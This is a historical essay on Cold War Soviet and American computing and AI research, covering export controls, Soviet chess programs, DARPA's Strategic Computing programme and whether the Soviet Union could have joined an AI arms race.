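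The best-known refusal concerned the Cyber 76, a $13 million computer that the Soviet Union had spent three years trying to buy from Control Data. Its stated purpose was weather forecasting for a United Nations programme. The company promised that its own technicians would look after the machine and that a program would flag any attempt to use it for something else. Time reported that Defense Department scientists were still alarmed, because the Pentagon used an earlier model in the series for much of its work on satellite data and codebreaking. President Carter changed his mind and his administration refused the licence.

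One Cyber 76 would have made no difference to Soviet industry, but it might have mattered a good deal to a secret project, since it was faster than any Elbrus-1 known to have reached a customer.

Other sales went through. In 1975 the airline Aeroflot bought two Univac computers, for about $5 million each, to handle reservations on international flights. It had still not computerised its domestic reservations when *Time*'s article appeared. IBM offered Czechoslovakia reconditioned System/360s at a quarter of their original price. Bohdan Szuprowicz, a specialist on Soviet computers, suspected that Moscow was buying only a sample of each advanced machine to copy. The KGB had evidently taken an IBM 360 out of West Germany in the late 1960s for the same purpose.

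Historians agree that buying and stealing technology saved the Soviet Union research costs, but they disagree about the other effects. Leese writes that the country cut back its own industry because the West seemed willing to sell. That fits badly with the decree of 1967 and with *Time*'s figures of $10 billion spent on the industry in 1970–75, at some 80 plants with 300,000 employees. Cappiello argues that export controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap. In her account, the Americans relaxed their rules enough to make foreign technology tempting, and the Soviet Union then depended on rivals who could withhold it. The country did depend on foreign technology for system software and for the Ryad designs. But the part of her argument about abandoned research is now weaker, because she relies on the older reading of the decree.

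Nobody has measured how much of the lag CoCom caused. CoCom alone cannot have caused the lag of the 1950s, when the Soviet Union was designing its own computers and complaining of too few factories. It probably had its largest effect on chip-making equipment, which the country could neither make well nor buy freely. A clearer test of CoCom's effect would be a case in which the West supplied everything, including the know-how that Bucy's panel wanted to protect.

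### The factory in Yerevan

One such case was the plated-wire memory plant in Yerevan, a turnkey factory that a Japanese company built, equipped and handed over ready to run. The contract called for a higher capacity than the company's own plants had, and included enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicates. Yet in its first 18 months the factory made fewer than 8 million bits of memory out of a possible 180 million. That was not quite enough memory for one medium-sized Ryad-2 mainframe, while full production would have been enough for more than twenty.

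The Japanese machinery could not make up for poor Soviet metal. The buyers had imported only the last stage of production, and the earlier stages were still Soviet. To get better metal, they needed a metalworks to change its methods for one small customer, and its own targets probably gave it no reason to do so. Other materials were lacking too. In 1969 the minister of instrument-making complained that industry was not producing high-quality steel strip and spring wire, or enough good magnetic tape and paper for punched cards.

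Another drawback of the purchase was that the Japanese company was itself giving up plated wire. Companies most readily sell technology they no longer need, so even a perfect plant in Yerevan would have made a type of memory that was becoming obsolete, though it still had military uses.

One factory is a small sample, and new factories often start badly. The CIA thought that turnkey plants could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. But Yerevan shows that the embargo was not always what held Soviet production back. A factory working from stolen blueprints would have had the same trouble with the metal, and would have lacked the machinery as well.

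### Catching up by 1990

The first Ryads appeared in about 1972, seven or eight years after the first System/360s. To catch up by 1990, the Soviet Union would have had to make 25 or 26 years of American progress in 18 years, advancing at about 1.4 times the American pace. Between the first and second generations of Ryads, it roughly matched the American pace. If it had started with the same lag in 1985, it would have had to advance two and a half times as fast as the Americans to catch up by 1990.

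More money would have narrowed the gap only a little. If the government had paid for everything in the 1967 decree and the factories had met every target, they would have made 24,300 computers in eight years. American factories made about 16,000 in 1970 alone. Full funding might also have brought the first Ryads out about a year earlier, since late chips and missing equipment had delayed them by about that long. The Soviet Union would then have been perhaps six years behind in mainframes instead of seven or eight. Choosing ICL as a partner would have brought better documentation, but ICL was itself falling behind IBM.

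Reform could have helped more. Experience at Penza suggests that putting designers and factories under one management removed a serious delay, and the Kazan plant would have had a reason to build Setun computers if it could have kept the profits. But suppliers, down to the makers of metal and paper, would have needed the same freedom, and engineers would have needed to be able to learn what their colleagues were doing. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, saw how extensive the changes would have to be. Leese quotes him telling the American Leslie Gelb in 1983 that the country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondering whether that was possible without a political one. Gelb published the remark from this off-the-record talk nine years later, so the wording may not be exact.

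If the Soviet Union had reformed this deeply in the mid-1960s, it might have come within two or three years of the Americans in some kinds of computer by 1990, but starting in 1985 would have been too late. The lag therefore looks mainly like a product of the Soviet system, and copying IBM's designs seems to have lengthened or shortened it by only a year or two. This judgement is weakest for high-priority military projects, where the leadership could override the ordinary rules if it cared enough.

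Some of the missing evidence may still exist. Production figures for the Yerevan plant after 1978 would show whether it only started slowly or never got the metal it needed. Records from factories that built both Soviet designs and copies would show whether the copies had fewer delays. The working papers behind the 1967 decree, which were still closed when Bodrova and her colleagues published its text, could settle whether the leadership ever saw a costed plan for a Soviet family of computers.

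## Soviet AI research and the limits on both sides

In 1964 the United States had more than ten times as many computers as the Soviet Union, yet *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR* (CIA, 1964) judged Soviet AI to be "about on a par" with American AI. The CIA expected Soviet researchers to advance at least as fast as Western ones, and thought major theoretical results were highly probable within five years. If this assessment was right, a country could be far behind in computers and still level in AI, so a shortage of computers alone would not show that the Soviet Union was too far behind for an AI arms race.

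### The CIA's study of 1964

The analysts thought Soviet work compared well with American work in search, in which a machine tries out possible solutions; pattern recognition, such as reading handwriting; and machine learning. Both countries had barely begun work on planning, in which a machine surveys a problem before working through it, and induction, in which it builds its own model of its surroundings. Soviet researchers also put great effort into modelling the brain. Physiologists who had studied conditioned reflexes wrote them out as algorithms, and by 1962 engineers at the Moscow Power Engineering Institute had used these algorithms to build a "learning machine".

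The CIA rated official support as substantial. Soviet officials wanted decision-making machines because they thought the economy was becoming too complex to manage without them. The CIA's analysts also took the unusual freedom of debate as a sign of official support. In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists met in Moscow to discuss, among other things, whether a machine could think. Glushkov told them that a machine might become smarter than one person or even a group, but never smarter than human society as a whole.

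The best experiments were small. At the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, Mark Aizerman taught a computer to recognise handwritten digits without telling it what to look for. He relied on his colleague E. M. Braverman's hypothesis that if each image is described by a few measurements and plotted as a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, different people's versions of the same digit should lie close together.

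In Aizerman's first method, the computer drew random flat boundaries between examples of different digits, then erased the pieces that separated nothing. It recognised 83 to 89 per cent of new examples, and 98 per cent when he combined seven variations. In the second method, each example had an influence that weakened with distance, and the computer classified a new point as the digit whose examples had the strongest combined influence there. After ten examples each of five digits, it identified all the new ones correctly. With all ten digits, it identified 85 per cent.

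The first method used at most 3,000 bits of memory, less than 400 bytes. Research on this scale needed clever mathematicians and some time on an ordinary computer, and the Soviet Union had both. Parity in AI in 1964 is therefore quite believable, but it is weak evidence of what would happen once the research needed bigger machines.

The CIA's comparison was also rough. Its analysts admitted that the field had no agreed standards, and they worked mainly from published Soviet papers. They put Soviet work on self-organising systems (machines that improve their own programs) two to three years behind American work in 1961, largely because a Kiev symposium that year resembled an American one from 1959. Some of their evidence came from Soviet researchers' reports on their own devices, such as a Kiev reading machine that had supposedly misread only 2 of 35,000 numbers.

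Their forecast about equipment did not hold up. They wrote that Soviet engineers would probably be able to build whatever the theorists designed. They also expected the field to move from digital computers to analogue circuits, perhaps modelled on the brain, which would have made a lag in ordinary computers matter less, but the field stayed with digital computers.

### Situational management

The Academy of Sciences first used the label "AI" for an official body in 1973, when it set up a council run by Germogen Pospelov, a former air force general. The leading ideas came from Dmitry Pospelov, a mathematician. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* uses the Academy's archives to reconstruct what the label covered at the time.

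Dmitry Pospelov worked on "situational management", the control of systems too large and irregular to describe in equations. One of his examples is a seaport, whose purpose is hard to reduce to a single quantity. No other port is quite like it, and it includes people who make their own decisions. An optimising program would need a formula for the whole port. Pospelov instead wanted the machine to store a description in something closer to ordinary language, with values such as "very far" and "quite far", and to reason about it roughly as an experienced dispatcher would. His collaborator, the psychologist Veniamin Pushkin, had studied railway dispatchers at work.

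Pospelov and Pushkin contrasted their approach with the General Problem Solver, an American program that treated a problem as a maze and chose the best path at each junction. They objected that real problems seldom come with the possible paths already laid out. Their own design, the giromat, was supposed to build a model of its surroundings and work out the paths itself. This required planning and induction, which the CIA had described as barely begun and which Western researchers also found hard.

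The Soviet programme produced few applications. Kirtchik mentions some trials in management, industry and medical diagnosis, and judges the programme more speculative than its American counterpart. The Granite project was meant to connect Soviet industry's separate computer systems in a network that could coordinate planners.

The leaders of Soviet AI research did not want to build an artificial mind. In 1986, while asking the Academy for a bigger AI programme, Germogen Pospelov told it that AI in the literal sense "does not exist and will not exist". He thought of a computer as a tool that stores human knowledge. The engineer Anatoly Dneprov had made the same argument in a 1961 science-fiction story. In it, 1,400 mathematicians in a stadium pass zeros and ones to each other for hours, then learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence that none of them could read. Dneprov concluded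 that a machine doing the same thing does not think either.

Some disagreed. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov held that a sufficiently complete model of a thinking being would be a thinking being, though he was very sceptical about the machines of his day. In 1964 the CIA reported that many Soviet researchers wanted machines to surpass the brain because they thought it had reached its limits. But the work of the group that controlled the official programme from the 1970s was closer to what Cade feared, a machine whose advice managers would come to depend on. The group was not aiming at I. J. Good's machine that designs its successor.

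Some of the strongest Soviet work was outside that programme. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, at the Institute of Control Sciences, were developing statistical learning theory, the study of how many examples a machine needs before its success on them reliably predicts its success on new cases. The number depends on how flexible the machine's rules are, since very flexible rules can fit any set of examples by chance. The theory later became famous abroad. Neither Vapnik and Chervonenkis nor Aizerman's competing group belonged to the Academy's AI bodies, which regarded statistical learning as a different subject.

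By the mid-1970s, Soviet specialists who compared their work with that of foreign colleagues believed they were equal in theory, and ahead in some areas, but behind in funding, training, equipment and applications. One of them described the American papers at a 1975 conference as narrow and lacking in theory, "but effective". Germogen Pospelov estimated in 1986 that 250 people worked on AI in the Soviet Union and probably several thousand in the United States. He was asking for money, so he had a reason to stress the gap, but he also linked it to the growing lag in computers and software.

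### Two chess contests

Chess offers a more direct comparison, because programs from the two countries played each other. In 1965 John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had helped organise the conference that gave AI its name, visited the Soviet Union. Alexander Kronrod's laboratory at the Institute of Theoretical and Experimental Physics (ITEP) in Moscow challenged him to a match. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Stanford-ITEP Match*, play began by telegraph on 22 November 1966 and lasted nine months. The Soviet program won 3–1, with two wins and two draws, although it ran on an M-20, a weaker machine than the American program's IBM 7090.

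The American program, which Alan Kotok had written as a student at MIT under McCarthy's supervision, considered only moves that looked promising. It examined four first moves, three replies to each, two moves at each of the next two steps, and one at each of the last four. This produced 48 lines of play, each eight plies (moves by one side) deep. The ITEP program examined every legal move but searched less deeply. The American program lost because its filter discarded good moves before the program had examined them. Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world chess champion, said that it "threw out the baby with the bath water".

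The ITEP program drew the two games in which it looked three plies ahead and won the two in which it looked five. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 possible lines at three plies and 24 million at five. A method called alpha-beta gives the same answer while skipping any move that one reply has already shown to be bad. At its most efficient, it has to check about 900 lines at three plies and 28,000 at five, so the deeper search still takes about thirty times as much work.

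The ITEP team needed a lot of machine time as well as the right method, and a correspondence match let a slow computer take as long as necessary. The American program was also about four years old and lacked alpha-beta. The result shows that a good Soviet group could beat a well-known American program of the early 1960s, but it is weak evidence of the best that American programmers could have done in 1967.

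Kronrod's removal shows that even a priority laboratory could be insecure. The Party reprimanded him for signing a letter defending Alexander Esenin-Volpin, a mathematician whom the authorities had put in an insane asylum for his anti-Communist views. ITEP's physicists, who resented the computer time spent on games, used the reprimand to remove him.

Mikhail Donskoy led members of the team in rewriting their program at the Institute of Control Sciences, and they named it Kaissa. In August 1974 it won the first world computer chess championship in Stockholm, winning all four of its games. Game AI Forum's *1st World Computer Chess Championship* lists 13 programs. Three finished with three points, including the American Chess 4.0, which ran on a CDC 6600.

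According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *ICL 4-70*, Kaissa's computer performed about 300,000 operations a second, roughly a seventh to a tenth of the speed of the CDC 6600. The machine was British, from the System 4 range of ICL, the company that the Soviet radio ministry had turned down as a partner in 1969. Kaissa's victory is therefore evidence about Soviet programmers and what a favoured institute could import, but not about Soviet factories' ability to build computers.

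ChessBase's *Computer chess pioneer Mikhail Donskoy passes on* (2009) describes how the programmers made up for the slow machine with better methods. At each depth, Kaissa stored the ten moves that had most often turned out best in other positions and tried those first. Alpha-beta search can skip more moves when good ones are tried early, and this change alone cut the time for a five-ply search to a tenth. Kaissa also let one side pass its turn to reveal the other side's threats. Chess programmers were still using versions of both ideas decades later.

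Four games are a small sample, and Kaissa was lucky, since it was losing for much of the last game before it won. It also never played Chess 4.0 in the championship, judging by the results table, where the program that beat Chess 4.0 finished with three points and Kaissa with four. At the next championship, in Toronto in 1977, Chess 4.6, an improved version of Chess 4.0, won all its games, and Kaissa tied with another program on three points, according to Game AI Forum's *2nd World Computer Chess Championship*.

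In its loss in Toronto, Kaissa made a move that showed how far such programs had come. It gave away a rook for no obvious reason, and most spectators assumed a programming error. When the programmers later entered the natural move instead, Kaissa displayed a queen sacrifice, which no one watching had seen, that would have let its opponent checkmate it.

Accounts differ on whether Soviet chess programs counted as AI. The Russian Virtual Computer Museum writes that people at the time considered them part of the field. Kirtchik found that the Academy's AI specialists classed Kaissa, which won the world title, as operations research because it did not imitate human thought. They preferred Botvinnik's Pioneer, which tried to reproduce how a master thinks. The official AI programme also favoured this approach and left out Kaissa's. Botvinnik worked on Pioneer for decades but never got a complete,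 competitive program.

### Visitors, conferences and Bratislava

Soviet and American AI researchers knew each other well. Wolfram writes in *Programmer of the Universe* that McCarthy learned Russian and regularly travelled to the Soviet Union. According to his friend Edward Fredkin, an American computer scientist and businessman, McCarthy planned to move there until Soviet tanks entered Czechoslovakia in 1968. Fredkin liked a good story, so he may have embellished the details.

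In September 1975 the main international AI conference met in Tbilisi, in Soviet Georgia. About 220 foreign scientists attended, including more than a hundred Americans. McCarthy sat on the international committee with Aksel Berg, the admiral who had established cybernetics as an official field in the Soviet Union. American and Soviet specialists had been discussing a joint laboratory since 1973, and in 1977 a Soviet group spent two weeks visiting MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, Xerox and IBM. These contacts slowed at the end of the decade, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

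In 1982, the Soviet bloc set up an International Basic Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence in Bratislava, Czechoslovakia, with about 25 scientists from socialist countries. In 1984, Fredkin and Guri Marchuk, the head of the Soviet state committee for science, proposed a conference there on AI and robotics, which would also discuss an international research centre. Western scientists would come only if the Soviet government first made some concession on human rights, such as settling Sakharov's case or letting a dissident computer scientist emigrate. Fredkin asked McCarthy and others which concessions they would accept.

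In 1984 Fredkin was trying to sell personal computers to the Soviet Union. That November Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy, ordered 100 for it and hoped to buy 10,000 more. Fredkin eventually delivered at least some of the computers.

A senior Soviet official offered to host American AI researchers, who bargained over Sakharov and showed no fear of giving away secrets. Monroe Newborn, a Canadian computer scientist who knew the Kaissa team, remembered Soviet scientists as eager to cooperate. Such openness would be odd in an arms race. If either government had thought machine intelligence was close and decisive, it would probably have kept its best people at home.

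Open conferences are a biased sample, though, because people on secret projects do not attend them. In 1964 the CIA believed that Soviet researchers had not published a significant part of their work on self-teaching machines. Wolfram writes that the Academy's Computation Center secretly supplied the KGB with technology such as speech recognition. When the American programmer Ken Thompson visited Botvinnik's team in 1982, the team explained its ideas but could not show him the computer or the program, according to ChessBase's *Ken Thompson*.

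A large secret programme would still have been hard to staff. By the Academy's count, the Soviet Union had 30 to 35 specialists in 1975 who could lead an AI project. This excluded people such as Vapnik, and probably military specialists. But if a secret project had taken even ten of the known leaders, foreign colleagues who met them at conferences would have had a good chance of noticing.

### Sixty million years on a Cray-1

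Parity in theory slightly supports the capacity premise. The separate danger premise is that the systems of the period could have become capable enough to do great harm. Comparing them with later AI helps assess it. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model that could write fluent text and answer many questions, took about 3 × 10²³ floating-point operations to train.

A Cray-1 could perform at most 160 million such operations a second, or about 5 × 10¹⁵ in a year of running day and night. At that rate, the computation would take about 60 million years. The table repeats the calculation for larger collections of machines, all at peak speed. The second row covers every ten-processor Elbrus-2 installed by 1989, and the third covers about as many supercomputers as Cray Research delivered from 1976 to 1984.

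| Computers | Operations in a year | Years to train GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| One Cray-1 | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 60 million |
| Five Elbrus-2s with ten processors each | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 20 million |
| 63 Cray-1s | 3.2 × 10¹⁷ | Nearly 1 million |

A secret government project with ten Cray-1s for ten years would have had one 600,000th of the computing it needed. If computers double in speed every two years, a country seven years behind has machines about eleven times slower. That is a serious handicap in a close contest, but it is tiny compared with the 600,000-fold shortfall that the leader also faced.

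Running the finished model in 1980 would also have been impractical for either side. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers and performs about two operations with each of them for every word or piece of a word it writes. A Cray-1 would have taken at least 36 minutes per word. At two bytes each, the numbers alone would have filled 1,750 of the Soviet Union's best disk drives.

GPT-3 is also a lenient standard, because it could not design its own successor and nobody thinks it could take over a country. The more capable models that followed took far more computing to train.

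### Better methods and cruder machines

One objection is that GPT-3's training method was wasteful. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the text that GPT-3 needed, so more economical ways of learning must exist, and someone might have found one in 1975. In chess, better search methods greatly reduced the computation needed. At five plies, alpha-beta can reduce 24 million lines to 28,000, a saving of more than 800 times, and Kaissa's list of good moves saved another factor of ten.

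There are reasons to doubt this, though no calculation can rule it out. Chess programs could get by with less computing because the game has simple, exact rules, but nobody has found an equally neat shortcut for learning about the world in general. The brain learns from relatively few examples, but it may well do far more computing each second than a Cray-1 did. Researchers looking for a better method would also have needed machine time for many failed attempts. Aizerman could test an idea on a few hundred handwritten digits, but testing a method that might learn a language would have taken far more computing.

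The objection is also a problem for the reply that the Soviet Union was too backward for an AI arms race. If a brilliant idea could have replaced a million-fold increase in computing, then the Soviet lag in chips and disks mattered much less, and the Soviet Union, with mathematicians such as Kolmogorov and Vapnik, was a plausible place for the idea to appear. Without such an idea, neither side could have built a dangerous intelligence, whatever the state of Soviet computing. The reply applies mainly to a narrow case between these two, where the best American computers were just good enough and Soviet ones were not. Nothing in the arithmetic suggests that the 1970s or 1980s were such a case.

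However, an unintelligent machine can still be dangerous. In 1964 the CIA noted that Aizerman's second method closely resembled one used in an American device for identifying sonar contacts, which was about to enter service. Misreading 15 per cent of handwritten digits is a nuisance, but a similar program that distinguishes submarines from whales could start a battle if an officer trusted it too much.

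A warning system that checked for missiles once a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks would report a nonexistent attack about every two years. A modest 1960s computer could run such a system, and how dangerous it is depends on who has to confirm the alarm and how long they have. The Soviet Union built automated warning and command systems within these limits. In the early 1960s, the Party journal *Kommunist* was already arguing that processes were becoming too fast for people to control and that automatic machines would have to take over. The surrender of control that Cade feared would require only that a government trust a machine, whether or not the machine was intelligent.

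## What Washington believed and what it did

The strongest answer to the argument that the Soviet Union was too backward for an AI arms race is that a government can race against a rival that exists only in its own intelligence reports. This answer could hold even if everything said about the weakness of Soviet disks and chips is true, but it needs evidence that people who controlled funding believed in such a rival and acted on that belief. The two American episodes that come closest to providing that evidence are an alarm about Soviet cybernetics in 1962 and a Pentagon programme of the 1980s that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence.

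### Schlesinger's memo

In the early 1960s Soviet researchers proposed a computer network that would link every enterprise in the country, process economic information as it came in and optimise the whole economy. According to Nautilus, the proposal alarmed CIA analysts, who suspected that cybernetics was becoming too powerful a tool in Soviet hands and raised the matter with the Kennedy administration. On 15 October 1962 John Ford, who led the agency's research on cybernetics, gave an informal talk about the threat at Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's house.

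In his memo, written the same month, Schlesinger warned that the "all-out Soviet commitment to cybernetics" would give the Soviet Union "a tremendous advantage". He thought that by 1970 it might run whole groups of industries by closed-loop control, in which a computer measures the results of a process and corrects it without waiting for a person. Because the computers would be "self-teaching", they would presumably get better at this with experience.

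He feared that the Soviet economy would outproduce the American one. That was a serious worry at the time, since President Eisenhower had always insisted that the Cold War was a contest between economic systems. But it is very different from the fear in the race claim. Nothing Nautilus quotes from the memo suggests that the United States should build a thinking machine first, or that either government might lose control of one.

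An expert panel then looked into the Soviet threat. Kurek writes that the CIA created the panel, while the Nautilus article doesn't identify its creator. Neither account includes the panel's conclusions or any resulting spending or policy. Both are short articles about Soviet computing, so these omissions are only weak evidence that no spending followed. Still, historians would find it hard to overlook a large American programme to match Soviet cybernetics. The timing also made it hard for the alarm to hold anyone's attention, because the day after Ford's talk, Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba.

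In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research, which went on to pay for much of American AI. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the office's agenda to its founder, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted computers to become helpmates for people. The Soviet threat played a clearer part in the creation of ARPA itself, which Eisenhower set up in the uproar after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

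### What the CIA counted and what the ministries refused

Four years after the memo, the CIA was still impressed by Soviet cybernetics. Its secret review, *Major Developments in the SovBloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966), reported that the number of Soviet cybernetics institutes had roughly doubled in a year. Analysts had also noticed four new journals, at least six large conferences and more than 100 computer centres that they had not seen before. Some of these centres might join several thousand others in a national network for collecting and processing information, and the analysts thought plans for this network had perhaps the highest priority in the long-range programme. They also thought Soviet progress in the field was speeding up, and noted that some Soviet writers expected cybernetic management to decide the contest between East and West. The agency's 1964 study had already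 rated Soviet AI about level with American AI.

Much of this evidence showed what the Soviet government wanted rather than what the country could do. Two of the six new institutes, in Yerevan and Baku, were reorganised from existing computer centres, so part of the growth was a change of name. The planned cybernetics centre in Kiev was to have housing for 6,000 people, but in 1965 Ukrainian officials had only finished the plans. The CIA analysts did record some doubts. They expected the advances in the BESM-6 to take years to reach widely available machines, and they found the network still at an early stage. But in the same summary they stated that Soviet efforts had markedly accelerated, and a busy official could easily have remembered only that.

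The network would have seemed less frightening when compared with the number of Soviet computers. The census of January 1970 found 5,500 in the whole country, many of them little more than large calculators. Putting one computer in each of several thousand centres would have used most of them.

The network's chief advocate was Viktor Glushkov, the Kiev cybernetician who had opposed copying IBM. The project, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, began in 1962, the year of Schlesinger's memo. Schlesinger had feared that self-teaching computers might be running Soviet industry by 1970, but that year the Soviet leadership refused the project the money it needed.

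Equipment shortages were one obstacle, but Nautilus puts most of the blame on the industrial ministries. Each ran its part of the economy like a private estate and did not want to share its information or its power to decide, as a common network would have required. A network would also have made it easier for others to check a ministry's figures, which officials at every level adjusted to please their superiors. The government brought computers into management on a large scale in the 1970s, but the ministries' separate systems could not work together.

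The results were nearly the opposite of what Schlesinger had feared. Nautilus reports that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure equals eight a day for every Soviet citizen, so the two counts almost certainly used different definitions of a document. A better illustration of the paperwork is that a factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to start making an ordinary flat iron.

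Peters (2012), in *Normalizing Soviet Cybernetics*, explains that cybernetics appealed to both reformers and officials because, after Stalin's death, it seemed to offer complete control of information without the violence. Scientists hoped it would change how the country was run, but by the early 1970s it had become part of the ordinary language of central management. American analysts seem to have made a related mistake in assuming that a dictatorship that had declared cybernetics a national policy could make its own ministries carry it out.

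### Who the rival was in Strategic Computing

In the second episode, DARPA spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on Strategic Computing, a programme whose declared aim was machine intelligence. This was the closest the United States came during the Cold War to the kind of state project implied by the race claim. Roland and Shiman wrote the programme's history under a contract with DARPA, which later withdrew its support. They had better access to records than an outsider normally would, but never all they asked for, and much of their account depends on interviews with people who were proud of the programme.

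The idea came from Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office. He thought that budget cuts in the 1970s had left the country's computer researchers short of money, and that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for large advances. He wanted to fund all three and was reluctant to promise particular products. His superior, Robert Cooper, liked the plan but doubted that Congress would pay for research without a visible purpose. Both men would have wanted the programme even without a foreign rival.

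In the autumn of 1981, just as Kahn's suggestion reached Cooper, Japan became a useful rival by unveiling its Fifth Generation project, a government programme to build fast computers for AI. Cooper thought the project was mainly meant to translate between Japanese and other languages and was no great threat to the United States. He and Kahn both visited Japan and came home believing that the Japanese were far behind in AI and had chosen the wrong technical approach.

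Congress was much more worried. Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in memory chips, and in 1983 the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* that AI would be next. That April, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to the danger, and recommended giving the programme substantially more than the $50 million requested for its first year. Cooper did not correct him. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he said later, and claimed that he had made his trip to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. The drafts of the plan support his account, though he may have enjoyed looking shrewd in hindsight.

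Kahn's first draft, from September 1982, justified the spending as competition with Japan. The May 1983 draft cited the Soviet Union instead. The October 1983 version promised "New-Generation" computing, an obvious reference to the Japanese project. While the named rival changed, the core research stayed much the same: better chips, computers with many processors, and AI software to run on them. The main addition in response to a Soviet threat was work on gallium arsenide, a material for chips that could survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. In 1984 DARPA handed that work to President Reagan's missile-defence programme.

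The Soviet Union mattered more to the size of the Pentagon's budget. Reagan nearly doubled defence spending, and his advisers wanted to spend the money on what they called asymmetric technology, weapons that adversaries could not match for at least five years. The administration saw Soviet weakness in high technology as an opportunity and spent more to exploit it. This is a problem for the argument from Soviet backwardness, which assumes that a leader with a large advantage has no reason to hurry. However, a government pressing its advantage can choose its own pace, and has less reason to skip tests than one that thinks it is about to lose.

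Reagan signed the first appropriation for Strategic Computing in December 1983. Fifteen months later the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union was falling further behind in computing and was unlikely to catch up. If the programme had been a race with Moscow, this would have been a good reason to slow down. Strategic Computing did lose funding in 1986 and 1987, but the cause was a law Congress had passed to reduce the federal deficit. Reagan protected missile defence from those cuts, which made them deeper for programmes like Strategic Computing. He is unlikely to have done this if he thought that machine intelligence would decide the Cold War.

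The spending also suggests that nobody in power thought so. Strategic Computing cost about $100 million a year on average, or about 0.002 per cent of American national output in the late 1980s. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 per cent in its most expensive year, a share 200 times as large.

### A vehicle, a pilot's assistant and a fleet headquarters

Cooper insisted that the plan include products for the army, air force and navy. The army's product was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a robot scout meant to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its target and report back. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built it as a large white box on eight wheels, with a video camera in front. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, it followed a kilometre of paved road at a slow walking pace. In the summer of 1987 it became the first vehicle to drive itself cross-country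 on a route it had planned from a digital map. By that November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour and could steer around plastic dustbins.

Roland and Shiman describe how haste harmed this project. The programme's manager, Clint Kelly, asked researchers what they could achieve by when, then raised their figures by about 20 per cent. DARPA added a demonstration six months before the first planned one, perhaps to have something to show at budget hearings. Martin Marietta's engineers could not risk failing in public, so they chose safe components and wrote software for the next demonstration. One obstacle-avoidance program worked only on roads, and its makers could not even test it in a car park.

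In the two months before the demonstration of June 1986, the engineers ran more than 400 tests, including 60 over the whole course, but nearly all of this effort went into one stretch of road near Denver. The vision system behaved differently from day to day, and shadows, dirt carried by tyres and low autumn sun all confused it. University researchers who wanted to try riskier ideas could seldom get time on the vehicle. One of them, Takeo Kanade, told a review panel the day after the successful demonstration of November 1987 that the project was "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining goals and cancelled the vehicle in April 1988. The army had shown little interest in the vehicle, and one officer pointed out that it would be an easy target because it was so big, slow and white.

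This is good evidence that public deadlines can distort testing, as the race claim also predicts. But the deadlines came from DARPA's need to impress Congress and the press, and no foreign competitor was about to finish first. The risk to the public was also small, because the vehicle was unarmed and drove on a test site.

The air force's Pilot's Associate was designed as a set of five cooperating expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They were meant to plan the mission, monitor the aircraft's condition, assess threats, suggest tactics and talk to the pilot. The project produced some useful parts, and pilots in F-16 fighters tried a system that recognised 200 spoken words. DARPA ended the project before a complete assistant was built.

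The navy's battle-management system did best. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, a program called FRESH kept track of which ships were ready and helped to assign them. By 1987 it could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours. The developers installed it in a room near the real headquarters and gave it the same data, but kept it separate so that a mistake could not affect operations. Naval officers used early versions and told the developers what to fix. This was a sensible way to test a machine that advises commanders, and nobody seems to have felt too rushed to test it this way.

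A related system on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson* recommended responses to possible attacks. Secrecy weakened its testing more than haste did. The university researchers developing it had no security clearance, so they worked with false data. The navy put in the real data and took it out before returning the program for improvement, so the researchers never saw how their system used the information it would depend on in battle.

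Expert advice also came late. In December 1984, a year after Congress had approved the programme, a Pentagon advisory board endorsed its military uses, but two members dissented. Robert Everett, who had helped to develop the computerised American air-defence system, thought that the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. The computer scientist Frederick Brooks feared that promising young scientists would waste years on problems that were not ready to be solved.

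By the late 1980s it was clear that Strategic Computing would not produce machine intelligence. DARPA turned towards very fast computers for scientific calculation, and the programme ended almost unnoticed in June 1993. This change began before the Soviet Union collapsed, so the collapse cannot explain it.

### The missile gap

Unlike the missile gap and, on one reading, the American atomic bomb, neither episode shows a mistaken belief causing a headlong race. Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, argues that the Americans twice raced against a rival that was not racing.

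In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Sputnik followed in October, and in November an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned that the United States was falling dangerously behind. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later recalled intelligence forecasts that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. That many missiles might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and did not join RAND's generous pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

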